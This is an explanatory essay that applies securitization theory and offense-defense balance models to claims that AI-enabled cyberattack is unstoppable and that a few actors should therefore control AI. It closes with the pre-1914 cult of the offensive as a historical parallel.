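# Securitization theory and the political uses of claims that AI attack is unstoppable

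## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory, a framework from international relations, explains how people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, and how their acceptance allows measures that would not pass in ordinary politics. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others at a peace research institute in Copenhagen developed it from the late 1980s, so it is also called the Copenhagen School. Their cases included the Cold War, migration and the environment, but AI has produced similar episodes. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model it had built, warned that people could use it to mass-produce fake news, impersonations and spam, and held back the full version until November. OpenAI alone decided how long the restriction would last.

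A stronger warning has since become common: AI gives attackers an advantage that no defense can overcome, so only a few companies or agencies should control it. Whether this is true is a technical and economic question. The Copenhagen scholars set out to answer political questions about claims of this kind, such as how they affect the people who hear them and what they allow the speaker to do next.

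### Security as an act

In the 1980s many scholars wanted to widen the idea of security beyond armies to include poverty, pollution or human rights. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that they had not questioned two assumptions, that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. He challenged the first using the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some sentences do things rather than describe them. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding, or makes a bet, changes the situation by speaking. Wæver argued that "security" works the same way. By saying it, a state representative moves an issue into a special category and thereby "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it."

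Wæver took his account of what makes security issues special from war. For Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, going to war is a political choice, but once war has begun each side has to use everything it has to win, since the winner will dictate terms to the loser. Wæver extended this logic beyond armies. Any military, economic or political danger that could end a state's capacity to govern itself would have the same effect, because nothing else on the agenda matters if the state falls. The danger therefore comes first, and limits on how to fight it start to seem dispensable. A speaker who persuades people that an issue belongs in this category gains both priority for the issue and freedom from those limits.

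Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They sorted issues by how a society handles them. The state leaves some issues alone. Others are political, meaning that governments debate them in public, spend money on them and legislate by the usual procedures. Governments handle securitized issues outside those procedures. An issue can move between these categories over time, and its category need not reflect how much harm it does. In the standard example, given in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), road traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, but governments since 2001 have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

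### From warning to emergency

The process begins with a securitizing actor, the person or body that declares something to be in mortal danger. In 1995 Wæver mostly had state elites in mind. Baele and Thomson report in *Securitization Theory* that by 1998 the list had grown to include bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. A company can therefore be a securitizing actor.

The actor speaks for a referent object, the thing whose survival is at stake. The object must have a recognized claim to survive. A state usually has one, and a nation, a religious community, an economy or an animal species may have one too. Most of these cannot speak for themselves. Wæver wrote that "society" never speaks, "it is only there to be spoken for", and it becomes clear only in hindsight how much standing a self-appointed spokesman had.

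The claimed threat must be existential, meaning the actor must argue that without urgent action the referent object will perish or lose what makes it what it is. A warning of serious but bearable harm does not qualify.

So far the actor has only made an attempt, called a securitizing move. It succeeds when the relevant audience accepts it. The audience is whoever's agreement the actor needs, such as a legislature, a cabinet, a body of officials or the voters. Their acceptance legitimizes extraordinary measures, which break or bypass rules that would normally bind the actor. Examples are emergency decrees, secrecy, detention without trial and force. In a later definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), Buzan and Wæver emphasize an "intersubjective understanding", a belief that members of a political community share about what endangers them and how urgently they must respond.

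Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required only that the claim resonate enough to make the measures possible, not that the measures follow at once. Rita Floyd, a political scientist who has tried to develop an ethics for the theory, is stricter. In an interview with E-International Relations, she distinguishes "rhetorical" securitization, in which a claim meets mostly silent consent, from full securitization, in which the securitizing actor, or someone under its power, also changes behavior. The distinction matters for AI because alarming statements are much more common than binding measures.

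The 1998 book's definition is demanding enough that OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was at most a weak securitizing move, even though it combined a warning with a restriction. The dangers OpenAI named were fake news and spam, which fall far short of threatening the survival of a state or a species. The company departed from its field's habit of open publication by withholding its own product, but it broke no law and needed nobody's vote.

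Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe three conditions that make a securitizing move more likely to succeed, though none guarantees success. The first is that the claim follows a plot with a mortal threat, a point of no return close ahead, and a way out if the audience acts in time. The second is that the speaker has authority with the particular audience, which often comes with an office but can also come from expertise or reputation. The third is that the alleged threat has a history of harming people. Tanks on a border, for example, are easier to present as a mortal danger than something nobody has learned to fear.

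In a passage from early 1989 that he reprinted in the essay, Wæver observed that whoever invokes security to ward off one specific challenge raises the stakes and risks a more general loss of authority if the move fails. Words alone are also not enough, because the speaker must have the means to block the development, whether an army, a police force or enough cohesion in the ruling group to use them.

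### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver also criticized the assumption that more security is always better, with Eastern Europe in mind. The communist governments there treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a possible threat to the system's survival. Anyone who pushed openly for change therefore risked giving the state a pretext to respond in the name of security, without the ordinary limits on its power. Wæver compared this to a game in which the opponent may change the rules whenever he likes.

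Wæver argues that the way out was to give Eastern bloc rulers fewer occasions to invoke security, an approach he summed up as "less security, more politics!" West Germany's Ostpolitik, Willy Brandt's policy of rapprochement with the East, accepted the existing borders and regimes for the time being to take away the regimes' excuses for repression. On this reading, negotiations over human rights and "interference in domestic affairs" were bargaining over which matters a government could still call security. In 1989 the regimes collapsed from the center. Nobody in the elite wanted to issue the call to order, and invoking security no longer worked. Wæver concedes that détente did not directly cause the collapse, but he thinks it helped create the conditions for it.

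He applied the same thinking to the environment, which well-meaning activists wanted to call a security issue because the label mobilizes people. Environmental damage is mostly unintended, whereas traditional security thinking assumes that someone intends harm. Using the label brings in the state, and often the military, to deal with problems that central agencies handle badly. It also encourages people to look for culprits abroad rather than at their own emissions. Like Buzan, he leaned toward treating pollution as an economic matter, so that producers, consumers and tax officials would have to account for its costs.

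Desecuritization is the movement of an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary political bargaining. The 1998 book recommends it as the better "long-range option" but does not rule out securitization. Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) adds a reason for that preference that bears directly on claims about secret capabilities. Securitization can carry a right to keep information from the public, so people who have accepted an emergency may then lack the facts that would have led them to call it off. Hansen considers it a crucial issue whether an audience can withdraw its consent.

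Hansen also shows that desecuritization is not always benign. It can mean that a conflict has been resolved, but it can also mean that a new enemy has replaced the old one, or that the parties have stopped using the language of security while the larger conflict still looms. In other cases the issue drops out of politics, and vulnerable people lose the attention they needed. Hansen's example is the women who had fought in Sierra Leone's civil war, who were cut off from the money and attention that male ex-fighters received. Other critics say that climate change is dire enough to warrant securitizing. Wæver's preference for desecuritization relies heavily on a case in which the securitizing elites were defending dictatorships, and it does not automatically apply to a danger that ordinary politics is too slow to meet.

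### Who has to agree, and how anyone can tell

The most persistent criticism of the theory concerns the role of the audience. In 1995 Wæver wrote that an issue belongs to security "when the elites declare it to be so", which suggests that their declaration is enough. In 1998 he and his co-authors held that nothing is securitized until an audience accepts it. Stritzel sees two separate centers of gravity in the theory, the act of speaking and a social process of persuasion. Thierry Balzacq emphasized the social process in 2005, arguing that a securitizing move is an exchange in a particular setting between parties of unequal power, and that the audience helps decide the outcome.

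In practice, it is hard to observe whether an audience has accepted a claim. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reviews proposals for doing so. One scholar suggested treating a change of policy as the sign of acceptance. But policies change by degrees, and, more seriously, if the new policy is the evidence that the audience was persuaded, the persuasion can't also explain the policy. Mark Salter divided the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of a convincing case. Balzacq and colleagues recommend looking for the "enabling audience", whose consent empowers somebody to act. They cite Paul Roe's study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win the moral support of the public but got the formal support of Parliament, which was enough to go to war.

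Adam Côté made the related point in 2016 that who the audience is often depends on the context of the case, in a passage quoted in an essay at E-International Relations. For each measure, one can find out who was in a position to refuse it, what those people heard, and whether they refused. When a firm restricts its own model, perhaps almost nobody outside the firm could have refused, and then the idea of an accepting audience explains very little. Wæver has accepted criticism of the concept at least in part, conceding that the term "audience" needs "a better definition and probably differentiation".

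### Speeches and routines

McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008), found the framework too narrow because it focuses on the speech of dominant actors, the moment in which they intervene, and the naming of threats, and so misses other ways in which people construct security. The Paris School, a group of scholars around Didier Bigo, went further. In their view, insecurity comes less from dramatic speeches than from the daily work of professionals such as police, border guards, intelligence officers and database designers. Croft groups Bigo with Jef Huysmans under the heading of "insecuritization" theory. Baele and Thomson's examples of such practices include putting up border fences, linking security databases to databases built for other purposes, and founding specialist agencies. These measures take effect without any minister announcing a mortal threat, and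 they gradually lead the public to see issues such as migration as mortal threats.

In *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), a symposium on Floyd's work, the lawyer Fiona de Londras gives a telling example. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which obliged every member state to rewrite parts of its criminal law and set up a committee to monitor progress. Dozens of further duties followed, including some on airline passenger data and biometric records. The audience accepted this securitizing move unusually quickly, but the measures were designed to be permanent. De Londras doubts that "extraordinary" is still the right word for them, and she sees almost no way back to ordinary politics.

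Hansen defends the Copenhagen position. She argues that when officials seem to act without any prior political decision, either earlier audiences approved the practice so often that nobody needs to repeat the approval, or nobody ever approved it. In the second case, critics can expose the practice and force politicians to take responsibility for it or curb it. This argument works well where there is a parliament and a free press, but less well where the practice is secret or takes place inside a private company. Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum met a version of the same problem when they extended the theory to cyber security, and more recent studies apply the theory to speeches and policy documents on AI. The two accounts are more compatible than their advocates sometimes allow, since a speech can lead to a vetting procedure or a list of approved customers that stays in use after the speech is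 forgotten.

### Threats, risks and humanity

Another dispute is over what kind of response security talk calls for. Olaf Corry, writing on climate policy in 2012, contrasted the logic of threat with the logic of risk. A threat is a direct cause of harm, usually with somebody behind it, and the natural reaction is to defeat it or fend it off. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible. Because a condition can't be defeated, the reaction is long-term precaution, such as monitoring, spare capacity and better building codes.

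Roe gives an everyday example in his reply to Floyd. A city suffers a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. The police can arrest the burglars, which removes the threat. Householders can install alarms and fences, which leaves the burglars at large but makes burglary harder; Roe calls this management. Or the city can open youth centers and help people into jobs, which changes the relationship that produced the crime. All three are security policies, but only the arrests resemble the emergency action that the Copenhagen School describes. Roe accuses Floyd of treating that logic as the whole of security.

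The distinction explains much of the political force of the word "unstoppable". As long as people think of AI-assisted attacks as a risk, the obvious remedies are patching software, keeping backups and buying insurance, which are routine and widely shared. If someone establishes that no such remedy can ever suffice, managing the risk is no longer an option. The remaining option is to keep the capability out of other people's hands, which requires someone to control access to it.

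The Copenhagen School originally expected most securitization to happen at a middle level, among states and nations. Rival groups easily cast each other as threats, while a speaker who appeals on behalf of all mankind has trouble finding an audience. Buzan and Wæver revised that view in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). They use macrosecuritization for claims that follow the usual pattern but have a referent object larger than a state, up to civilization or humanity, and that group many smaller conflicts under one heading. During the Cold War, for example, a local land dispute could become a front in a global struggle.

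Climate change is a more recent case. Kristensen and Mortensgaard, in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, show how this planetary threat has changed the way people see the ice sheet, which they now regard as a danger to coastal towns on the other side of the world and to itself. Similarly, a claim that AI endangers humanity can turn a small decision, such as whether a laboratory posts a model's parameters online, into a question of human survival. Because humanity has no parliament that could accept or reject the claim, in practice a smaller body, typically a national government, accepts it on humanity's behalf, and the measures that follow are also national.

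### A securitizing move can be true

Securitization theory is about the decision to treat a threat as a matter of survival, a decision that someone must make even when a foreign army is crossing the border. In a 2011 sentence quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, Wæver locates "securityness" in the handling of threats and not in the threats themselves. Balzacq and Stefano Guzzini, cited in E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory*, similarly say that an issue's treatment as a security problem does "not necessarily" depend on objective conditions, though it may. Critics in mainstream security studies have long suspected that the theory cannot take real dangers seriously, because if security is whatever a persuasive elite says it is, a real invasion and an invented one look the same. Some of Wæver's phrasing invites this criticism,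 but his considered position is narrower than the one they attack.

Calling a statement a securitizing move classifies what the speaker is doing with it, but leaves open whether it is true. In Austin's example, "There is a bull in the field" can be a warning, which is an act. Whether there is a bull is a separate question, and the only way to answer it is to look. A landowner who wants to keep walkers off the grass has a motive for saying there is one, which is a good reason to check but not evidence of whether the bull is there.

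People just as readily make the opposite mistake of thinking that an audience's acceptance shows a claim was correct. Audiences accept claims for many reasons, including the plot, the speaker's rank and old fears. Even a true claim does not settle what to do, because the danger may be real and a lesser measure may be enough. Judging a claim about unstoppable attack therefore requires separate evidence of at least how large the danger is and whether the proposed control would reduce it, which securitization theory does not provide.

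### Floyd's test for a just securitization

Floyd's contribution is to say what such evidence would have to show. She borrows from the just war tradition, which for centuries has tried to limit a practice it does not expect to abolish. Floyd, in the *Symposium introduction*, gives five criteria for starting a securitization:

1. **Just reason.** There must be an "objective existential threat", one that endangers the survival or essential character of its object "with a sufficiently high probability".
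2. **Just referent.** The object must deserve defending. Human beings qualify in themselves; political orders, ecosystems and species qualify by serving basic human needs, and a political order must also respect the needs of outsiders.
3. **Right intention.** The actor must sincerely aim to protect the object it named.
4. **Proportionality.** The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and only the good named in the just cause counts.
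5. **Chances of success.** Securitization must have a reasonable chance of success, and a better one than less harmful alternatives, ordinary politics included.

The just reason and the just referent together make up what Floyd calls the just cause, and without it none of the other conditions can be met. In a note to the second criterion, she accepts only democratic states as just referents, because only they protect the need for autonomy. Under the fourth, a firm's revenue or a country's technological lead would not count in favor of a restriction that its backers had justified as protection for the public. Under the fifth, every emergency measure must be weighed against milder alternatives. Floyd judges that comparison by the available evidence, so a decision is not unjust merely because it turned out badly.

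Her third criterion is meant to help exclude "agent-benefiting" securitization, in which the securitizing actor gains more than the thing it claims to protect. But a sincere actor can also gain. For example, a company can honestly fear what its product would do in the wrong hands and still profit from being the only one allowed to sell it. Intentions are also hard to document from outside, while costs, benefits and alternatives leave written records, so in practice assessments will depend mostly on the fourth and fifth criteria.

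Securitization that meets all five conditions is permissible, but Floyd argues in *When is securitization morally required* (2024) that it becomes a duty only when it is also the last resort. She also argues that the measures must address only the threat that prompted them, do as little harm as possible and respect a limited set of human rights. The actors must end the emergency once the threat is gone, preferably in public, and must end it immediately if it was unjust from the start.

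In the symposium, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale objects to her chance-of-success condition because it would have condemned slave revolts that had no prospect of winning but that people now regard as heroic. The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that those in charge would ever apply the criteria, because they commonly deny that they are securitizing anything and act in moments of excitement and anxiety, when few people weigh probabilities. If he is right, the criteria will be most useful for judging past decisions, once the archives and intelligence estimates are available.

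## What it means to say that attack cannot be stopped

Securitization theory does not settle whether a threat is real, so judging a claim that attack is unstoppable requires other tools. The main one is the offense-defense balance, which scholars of war use to compare the difficulty of attacking and defending.

In an influential account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divided this idea into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. Claims about AI-assisted attack mostly concern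 the first question.

Jervis also explained that if attack has the advantage, a war may be over before a state can mobilize, so the state cannot wait for unambiguous evidence that its rival is building new weapons. People who believe attack has the advantage therefore have a reason to act on thin evidence, whether or not they are right. Europe's leaders held this belief in 1914, but trench warfare favored the defense.

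*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) expresses the balance as a ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. For computer attacks, one can replace territory with whatever the attacker wants. If a hospital group has spent $1 million on security, and a criminal gang would need $3 million to break in and lock the patient records, the ratio is 3 to 1, meaning attack costs more than defense.

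### Three different claims

Suppose new AI tools cut the gang's costs from $3 million to $1.5 million. Attack has become cheaper, but it still costs more than defense, which costs $1 million. If the gang's costs fall to $500,000, the ratio of attack costs to defense costs is 0.5. Attack is then cheaper than defense, which is what offense dominance means.

The hospital group may still have a good option. Suppose it spends another $1 million on faster patching and on separating patient records from the rest of its network, which raises the gang's costs to $1.8 million. The ratio is now 0.9, so attack is still cheaper than defense. But a gang that expects a $1 million ransom would lose money on the attack, and hospitals with good backups may not need to pay at all.

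The claim that attack is unstoppable is much stronger. It means that nothing the hospitals could afford, now or later, would keep the damage tolerable. To support it, someone would have to show what further spending on defense would achieve, what the attacker stands to gain, and how much damage the victim can absorb. Evidence that attacks are getting cheaper does not show any of these things.

### How more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

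A ratio measured at one level of spending also may not hold when both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), give the example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so doubling the investment much more than doubles the protection.

They apply the idea to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Imagine a program with N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The number of flaws that the attacker can expect to have to itself is

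A × (N − D) / N

If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, each flaw the attacker finds has a 20% chance of also being found by the defender. The attacker therefore keeps 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 flaws on average. The table gives the results for other levels of effort.

| Flaws the defender finds | Flaws the attacker keeps if it finds equally many | Flaws the attacker must find to expect to keep one |
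|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | impossible |

As both sides search harder, the attacker at first does better, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Beyond five discoveries each, the attacker does worse, because the defender has already closed most of the flaws the attacker finds. The last column shows how many discoveries the attacker needs to expect one usable flaw. It needs only two against a defender who has found five flaws, but all ten against a defender who has found nine. The claim that attack takes less effort than defense is therefore true in the middle of the table, but a defender who keeps searching can leave the attacker with no usable flaws.

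Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding flaws as equivalent to more effort, so if AI improves both sides' tools, both move down the table. Who gains depends on where they start and how far they move. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, but expect automation to favor defenders in the long run if defenders' tools become good enough.

That condition is hard to meet. The simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but developers constantly write new code, so defenders would have to find most flaws faster than developers introduce them. The model also counts a flaw as closed once the defender knows about it, although somebody still has to write a patch and every user has to install it, which can take far longer than finding the flaw. The model is too pessimistic in treating the two sides' discoveries as unrelated. Attackers and defenders who use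 similar AI tools may well find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

The pattern also does not hold for every kind of attack. In a simple model, a warship launches one interceptor at each incoming missile, and 80% of interceptors hit. Of ten missiles, two get past. If both sides launch ten times as many, twenty get past, so greater effort on both sides leaves the ship worse off. The ship could avoid this only by filling the sky with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt it could do without the interceptors getting in each other's way. They leave phishing, in which attackers trick people rather than software, to future work. Someone who claims that an AI-assisted attack is unstoppable should therefore be able to explain why it resembles the missiles more than the ten flaws.

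### Slayton and the cost of Stuxnet

The model leaves out the organizations that attack and defend. Rebecca Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), argues that their skill largely determines who has the advantage. She accepts that complex software favors attackers in principle, since defenders are unlikely to find every flaw first. But defenders have full access to their own systems, and a well-run organization can check software before using it, scan for flaws continually and install updates promptly. Slayton's policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) attributes most of attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to defenders' poor management. On this view, an offense-defense balance exists only for a specific operation, with a specific goal, between specific adversaries, and not for cyberspace as a whole.

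Her main case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. Breaking into a network can be cheap, but damaging centrifuges requires knowing how their operators control the pressure inside them. Engineers often pass on such knowledge by word of mouth, so the attackers needed spies as well as programmers. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton summarizes her estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions on defense. The attack therefore cost roughly ten times as much as the defense, and by her account it delayed Iran's program by less than three months.

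The Stuxnet attack went ahead anyway. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so neither was likely to worry much about the cost. She concludes that any useful measure has to include what each side stands to gain. Stuxnet is the reverse of the hospital example, where attack was cheaper than defense but not worth the gang's money.

The political scientist Brandon Valeriano, in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017), objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier because it was an enormous operation against an isolated and hardened target. Slayton replied that unusual events can be important, which is why people study the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl. She also stressed that her figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts. Her estimates give good reason to doubt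 that attackers always have the advantage, but they are not a reliable guide to the cost of an ordinary ransom attack.

Her figures also predate AI that can do much of a hacker's work. Skilled labor made up most of the cost on both sides, and AI could make some of that labor much cheaper. It would help less with knowledge that engineers have never written down, so sabotaging machinery may stay expensive for longer than stealing data.

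### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Some scholars doubt that the offense-defense balance is a usable concept. Keir Lieber, in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railroads, the artillery and small arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons, and challenged the conventional view that some innovations favor attackers and others defenders. Valeriano adds that it is hard to say what counts as an offensive weapon. Software is especially hard to classify, because a tool that finds flaws can be used either to exploit them or to fix them. Scholars have cited Stuxnet as evidence both that cyberattack is easy and that it is hard. In 2021, Blagden was still asking, in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, whether a meaningful balance exists.

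Glaser and Kaufmann reply that critics have exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure. Garfinkel and Dafoe defend the concept more modestly, speaking of "an" offense-defense balance defined for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. One can also estimate the direction of change without knowing the starting point, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) does. It notes that scholars lean toward thinking cyberspace favors offense but have reached no consensus, and it examines only how AI might shift the current balance.

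These replies defend the concept by narrowing it. An analyst can reasonably estimate whether AI makes it cheaper to extort money from small hospitals, but that estimate does not apply to power grids or military networks. These methods cannot establish that AI favors attack or defense in general.

### From unstoppable attack to concentrated control

The argument that only a few firms or agencies should control powerful AI needs more than a claim about the balance. Written out in full, it has five premises:

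1. The capability exists: AI can carry out the attack, or make it much easier.
2. People would use it to cause intolerable harm at scale.
3. Defense cannot adapt in time.
4. Restricting access would prevent the harm.
5. The chosen holder is safer than the alternatives.

The usual evidence for premise 1 is a demonstration in which a model finds a flaw and writes a working exploit. This evidence can be conclusive, but it doesn't show how often criminals or states will use the capability, or how much damage they will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, mostly by speeding up known methods, but that its exact effect on how often attacks happen is unknown. Part of the recorded increase may come from better detection.

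Premise 3 is most plausible for organizations with little money and old systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that a defender has to find every flaw, while an attacker can use any that the defender missed. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI tools also makes it hard for defenders in critical sectors to adopt them, a problem attackers don't have. These obstacles are serious, but governments could reduce them with subsidies, shared security services and testing standards, all of which belong to ordinary politics. Defense would have to be impossible, not just slow, to rule out these remedies.

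Whether restricting access would help depends on whom it keeps out. In the ten-flaw program, the attacker is left with 1.6 usable flaws whether each side finds two or eight. If AI raises only the defender's discoveries from two to eight, the attacker keeps 0.4, compared with 6.4 if it raises only the attacker's. A restriction could therefore do a lot of good if it reliably keeps out attackers but not defenders, but it would do a lot of harm if it mainly stops defenders. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which models flaws as a queue waiting for repair, likewise finds that successful exploits rise disproportionately when AI helps attackers more than defenders.

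*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a case in which a country's adversaries attack with frontier models while its own defenders cannot get anything equivalent because of price, infrastructure or another state's export decision. Attackers may also run open-weight models, whose safeguards they can remove. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) raises this problem and argues that AI agents will probably benefit attackers more than defenders. It proposes that defenders have hacking agents of their own. One can therefore accept much of premises 1 to 3 and still think that the urgent task is to equip defenders.

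Premise 5 is about institutions, so no test of a model's hacking ability bears on it. The relevant evidence is whether the holder can prevent theft, who can inspect its conduct, and what it gains from its position. Slayton warns that states that secretly stockpile software flaws for later attacks leave critical infrastructure exposed to anyone else who finds those flaws, so a government agency may not be the best holder. The comparison must also include arrangements without a single holder, such as access for many vetted organizations.

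Even someone fairly confident of each premise should be cautious about the conclusion. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. A supporter of control could answer that a one-in-three chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth a great deal. This is a fair reply to doubts about the size of the danger, but a weaker one to doubts about premises 4 and 5, because a restriction that disarms defenders, or a holder that abuses its position, could leave people worse off than no restriction.

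Premises 3 and 4 are also in tension. A capability that spreads too fast for defenders to adapt may spread too fast for anyone to contain. Many people who favor restriction answer that it only has to keep the tools from attackers until defenders have fixed the most dangerous flaws. That can be a sound argument, and the ten-flaw model supports it. But it assumes that defense can catch up, which contradicts the claim that attack is unstoppable, and it justifies restriction only until those flaws are fixed.

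## The belief in the offensive before 1914

Much of the theory about the offense-defense balance comes from the period before the First World War. In the two decades before the war, the general staffs that drew up Europe's war plans came to believe that an army could win quickly if it attacked early and in strength. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), called this belief a principal cause of the war. Other scholars have since disputed whether the generals held this belief and whether it explains their plans.

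### What the planners believed

By 1900 new technology had helped defenders more than attackers. Men in a trench with repeating rifles and machine guns could stop a much larger force in the open, barbed wire held attackers under fire, and railways brought up the defender's reserves. The Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 showed this. European armies sent observers to most of the battles, so in *1914 Revisited* (1986) the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks it unlikely that they missed the lesson.

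The Russo-Japanese War could also be read as support for the offensive, because Japan did most of the attacking and won, though with heavy losses. Alfred von Schlieffen, head of the German general staff from 1891, recognized the defenders' advantage in that war. According to Jack Snyder's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (1984), Schlieffen concluded that attackers would have to try harder. British and French officers argued that high morale could overcome firepower, and that attacking raised morale.

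Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, thought that better guns favored the attack. He calculated that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. He did not account for the defenders' cover. Suppose one in 100 of the defenders' shots hits a man in the open, but only one in 1,000 of the attackers' shots hits a man in a trench. In a five-minute advance, the attackers lose about 50 men at the slow rate of fire and about 500, a quarter of their force, at the fast rate. The defenders lose about 100 at the fast rate.

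Germany's Schlieffen Plan relied on speed. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and Russia would need about two months to deploy fully. Most of the German army would therefore march through neutral Belgium, overrun northern France in three or four weeks, encircle Paris, and then travel east to fight Russia. Schlieffen and his successor, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, knew that they had too few troops and that invading Belgium might bring in new enemies. Schlieffen's war games indicated that the French could defeat the attack by moving troops by rail, as their commander, Joseph Joffre, did in 1914.

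The elder Moltke, who had beaten France in 1870, had favored the safer plan of defending in the west and making a limited attack on Russia. In a 1912 staff war game of an eastern offensive, the French broke into Germany before the Germans could win. But Snyder found the staff had rigged the game by adding Belgian and Dutch troops to the attackers and leaving unrealistically few German defenders. In earlier games, a small German force had held off the French.

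Joffre later described France's Plan XVII as more "a full determination to take the offensive with all my forces assembled" than a battle plan. In August 1914 his army's attack into Alsace-Lorraine failed and left too few men to meet the Germans coming through Belgium. Van Evera thinks the German plan came close to success only because the French plan was equally foolish.

### How the belief made war more likely

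Van Evera's argument depends on how much a small advantage matters. Suppose two countries can each field 100 divisions, and one mobilizes in secret, so that it briefly has 110 divisions to the other's 100. The extra ten hardly matter if an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to advance, but they could decide the war if it needs only 5% more. People therefore fear falling behind more when they think attacking is easy.

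This fear encouraged leaders to mobilize early. In July 1914 Joffre warned the French cabinet that each day's delay would mean losing ten to twelve miles of territory. A head start is useful only if the other side doesn't notice it, and Russian and French leaders believed a country could mobilize secretly for a short time. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, hoped to conceal Russia's general mobilization, but the German ambassador arrived at his ministry holding one of the red posters announcing it. Van Evera estimates that governments usually detected signs of secret measures within 6 to 18 hours, so moving first could gain a country at most two to four days.

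The same reasoning applied to slower changes. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% over four years. In May 1914 the younger Moltke told Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the German foreign office, that Germany's enemies would be too strong in two or three years, and proposed that Germany provoke a war soon. If he had believed that German defenses could hold, he could have let the Russian program run its course.

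Belief in easy conquest also encouraged expansion, because it made new territory look both easy to take and necessary for safety. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. Kaiser Wilhelm II said in 1912 that the question for Germany was "to be or not to be". This is the kind of survival claim that the Copenhagen School describes, with the state as its referent object.

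The plans themselves required secrecy. The German army could not advance through Belgium without the railway junction at Liège, and it needed the bridges and tunnels there intact. It therefore had to surprise the Belgians, which meant attacking as soon as Germany mobilized and telling almost nobody beforehand. Bethmann Hollweg did not know about the planned attack, and the Kaiser may not have known either. Foreign governments, which knew even less, could not tell which of their own steps would start a war.

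A false belief that conquest is easy can create real danger. Germany enlarged its army after 1912 in the name of security, and Russia and France responded with even larger increases. German generals then cited those increases as a reason to fight soon. Russian officers feared that Germany would attack them if they fought Austria-Hungary, and Van Evera thinks they were largely right, given what the Germans believed. Even a Russian general who understood that trenches favored the defender would have had a reason to mobilize early. The belief helped bring about the attack that each side feared, but it did not make conquest easy.

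### What armies gained

Snyder argues that armies kept an offensive doctrine that their own war games contradicted because it served them as organizations. An attacker chooses the time and place, so staff officers can plan more in advance and improvise less. Diplomats and politicians have less to do once an offensive is under way, which gives the army more autonomy. The promise of a short, cheap and decisive war also brought German officers prestige and support for larger budgets.

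The connection is clearest in France. After the Dreyfus Affair, a scandal over the army's wrongful conviction of a Jewish officer for treason, the republican government distrusted the officer corps. It promoted officers for their politics, cut compulsory service to two years and wanted war plans to rely more on reservists. All sides agreed that an offensive required disciplined, long-serving troops and that short-service conscripts were fit only for defense. Officers who wanted longer service therefore had a reason to argue for attack. In 1911 Joffre and his allies forced out the commander-in-chief, Victor-Constant Michel, who had planned to use reservists to defend the Belgian border. Joffre took his place, and in 1913 he won the return of three-year service.

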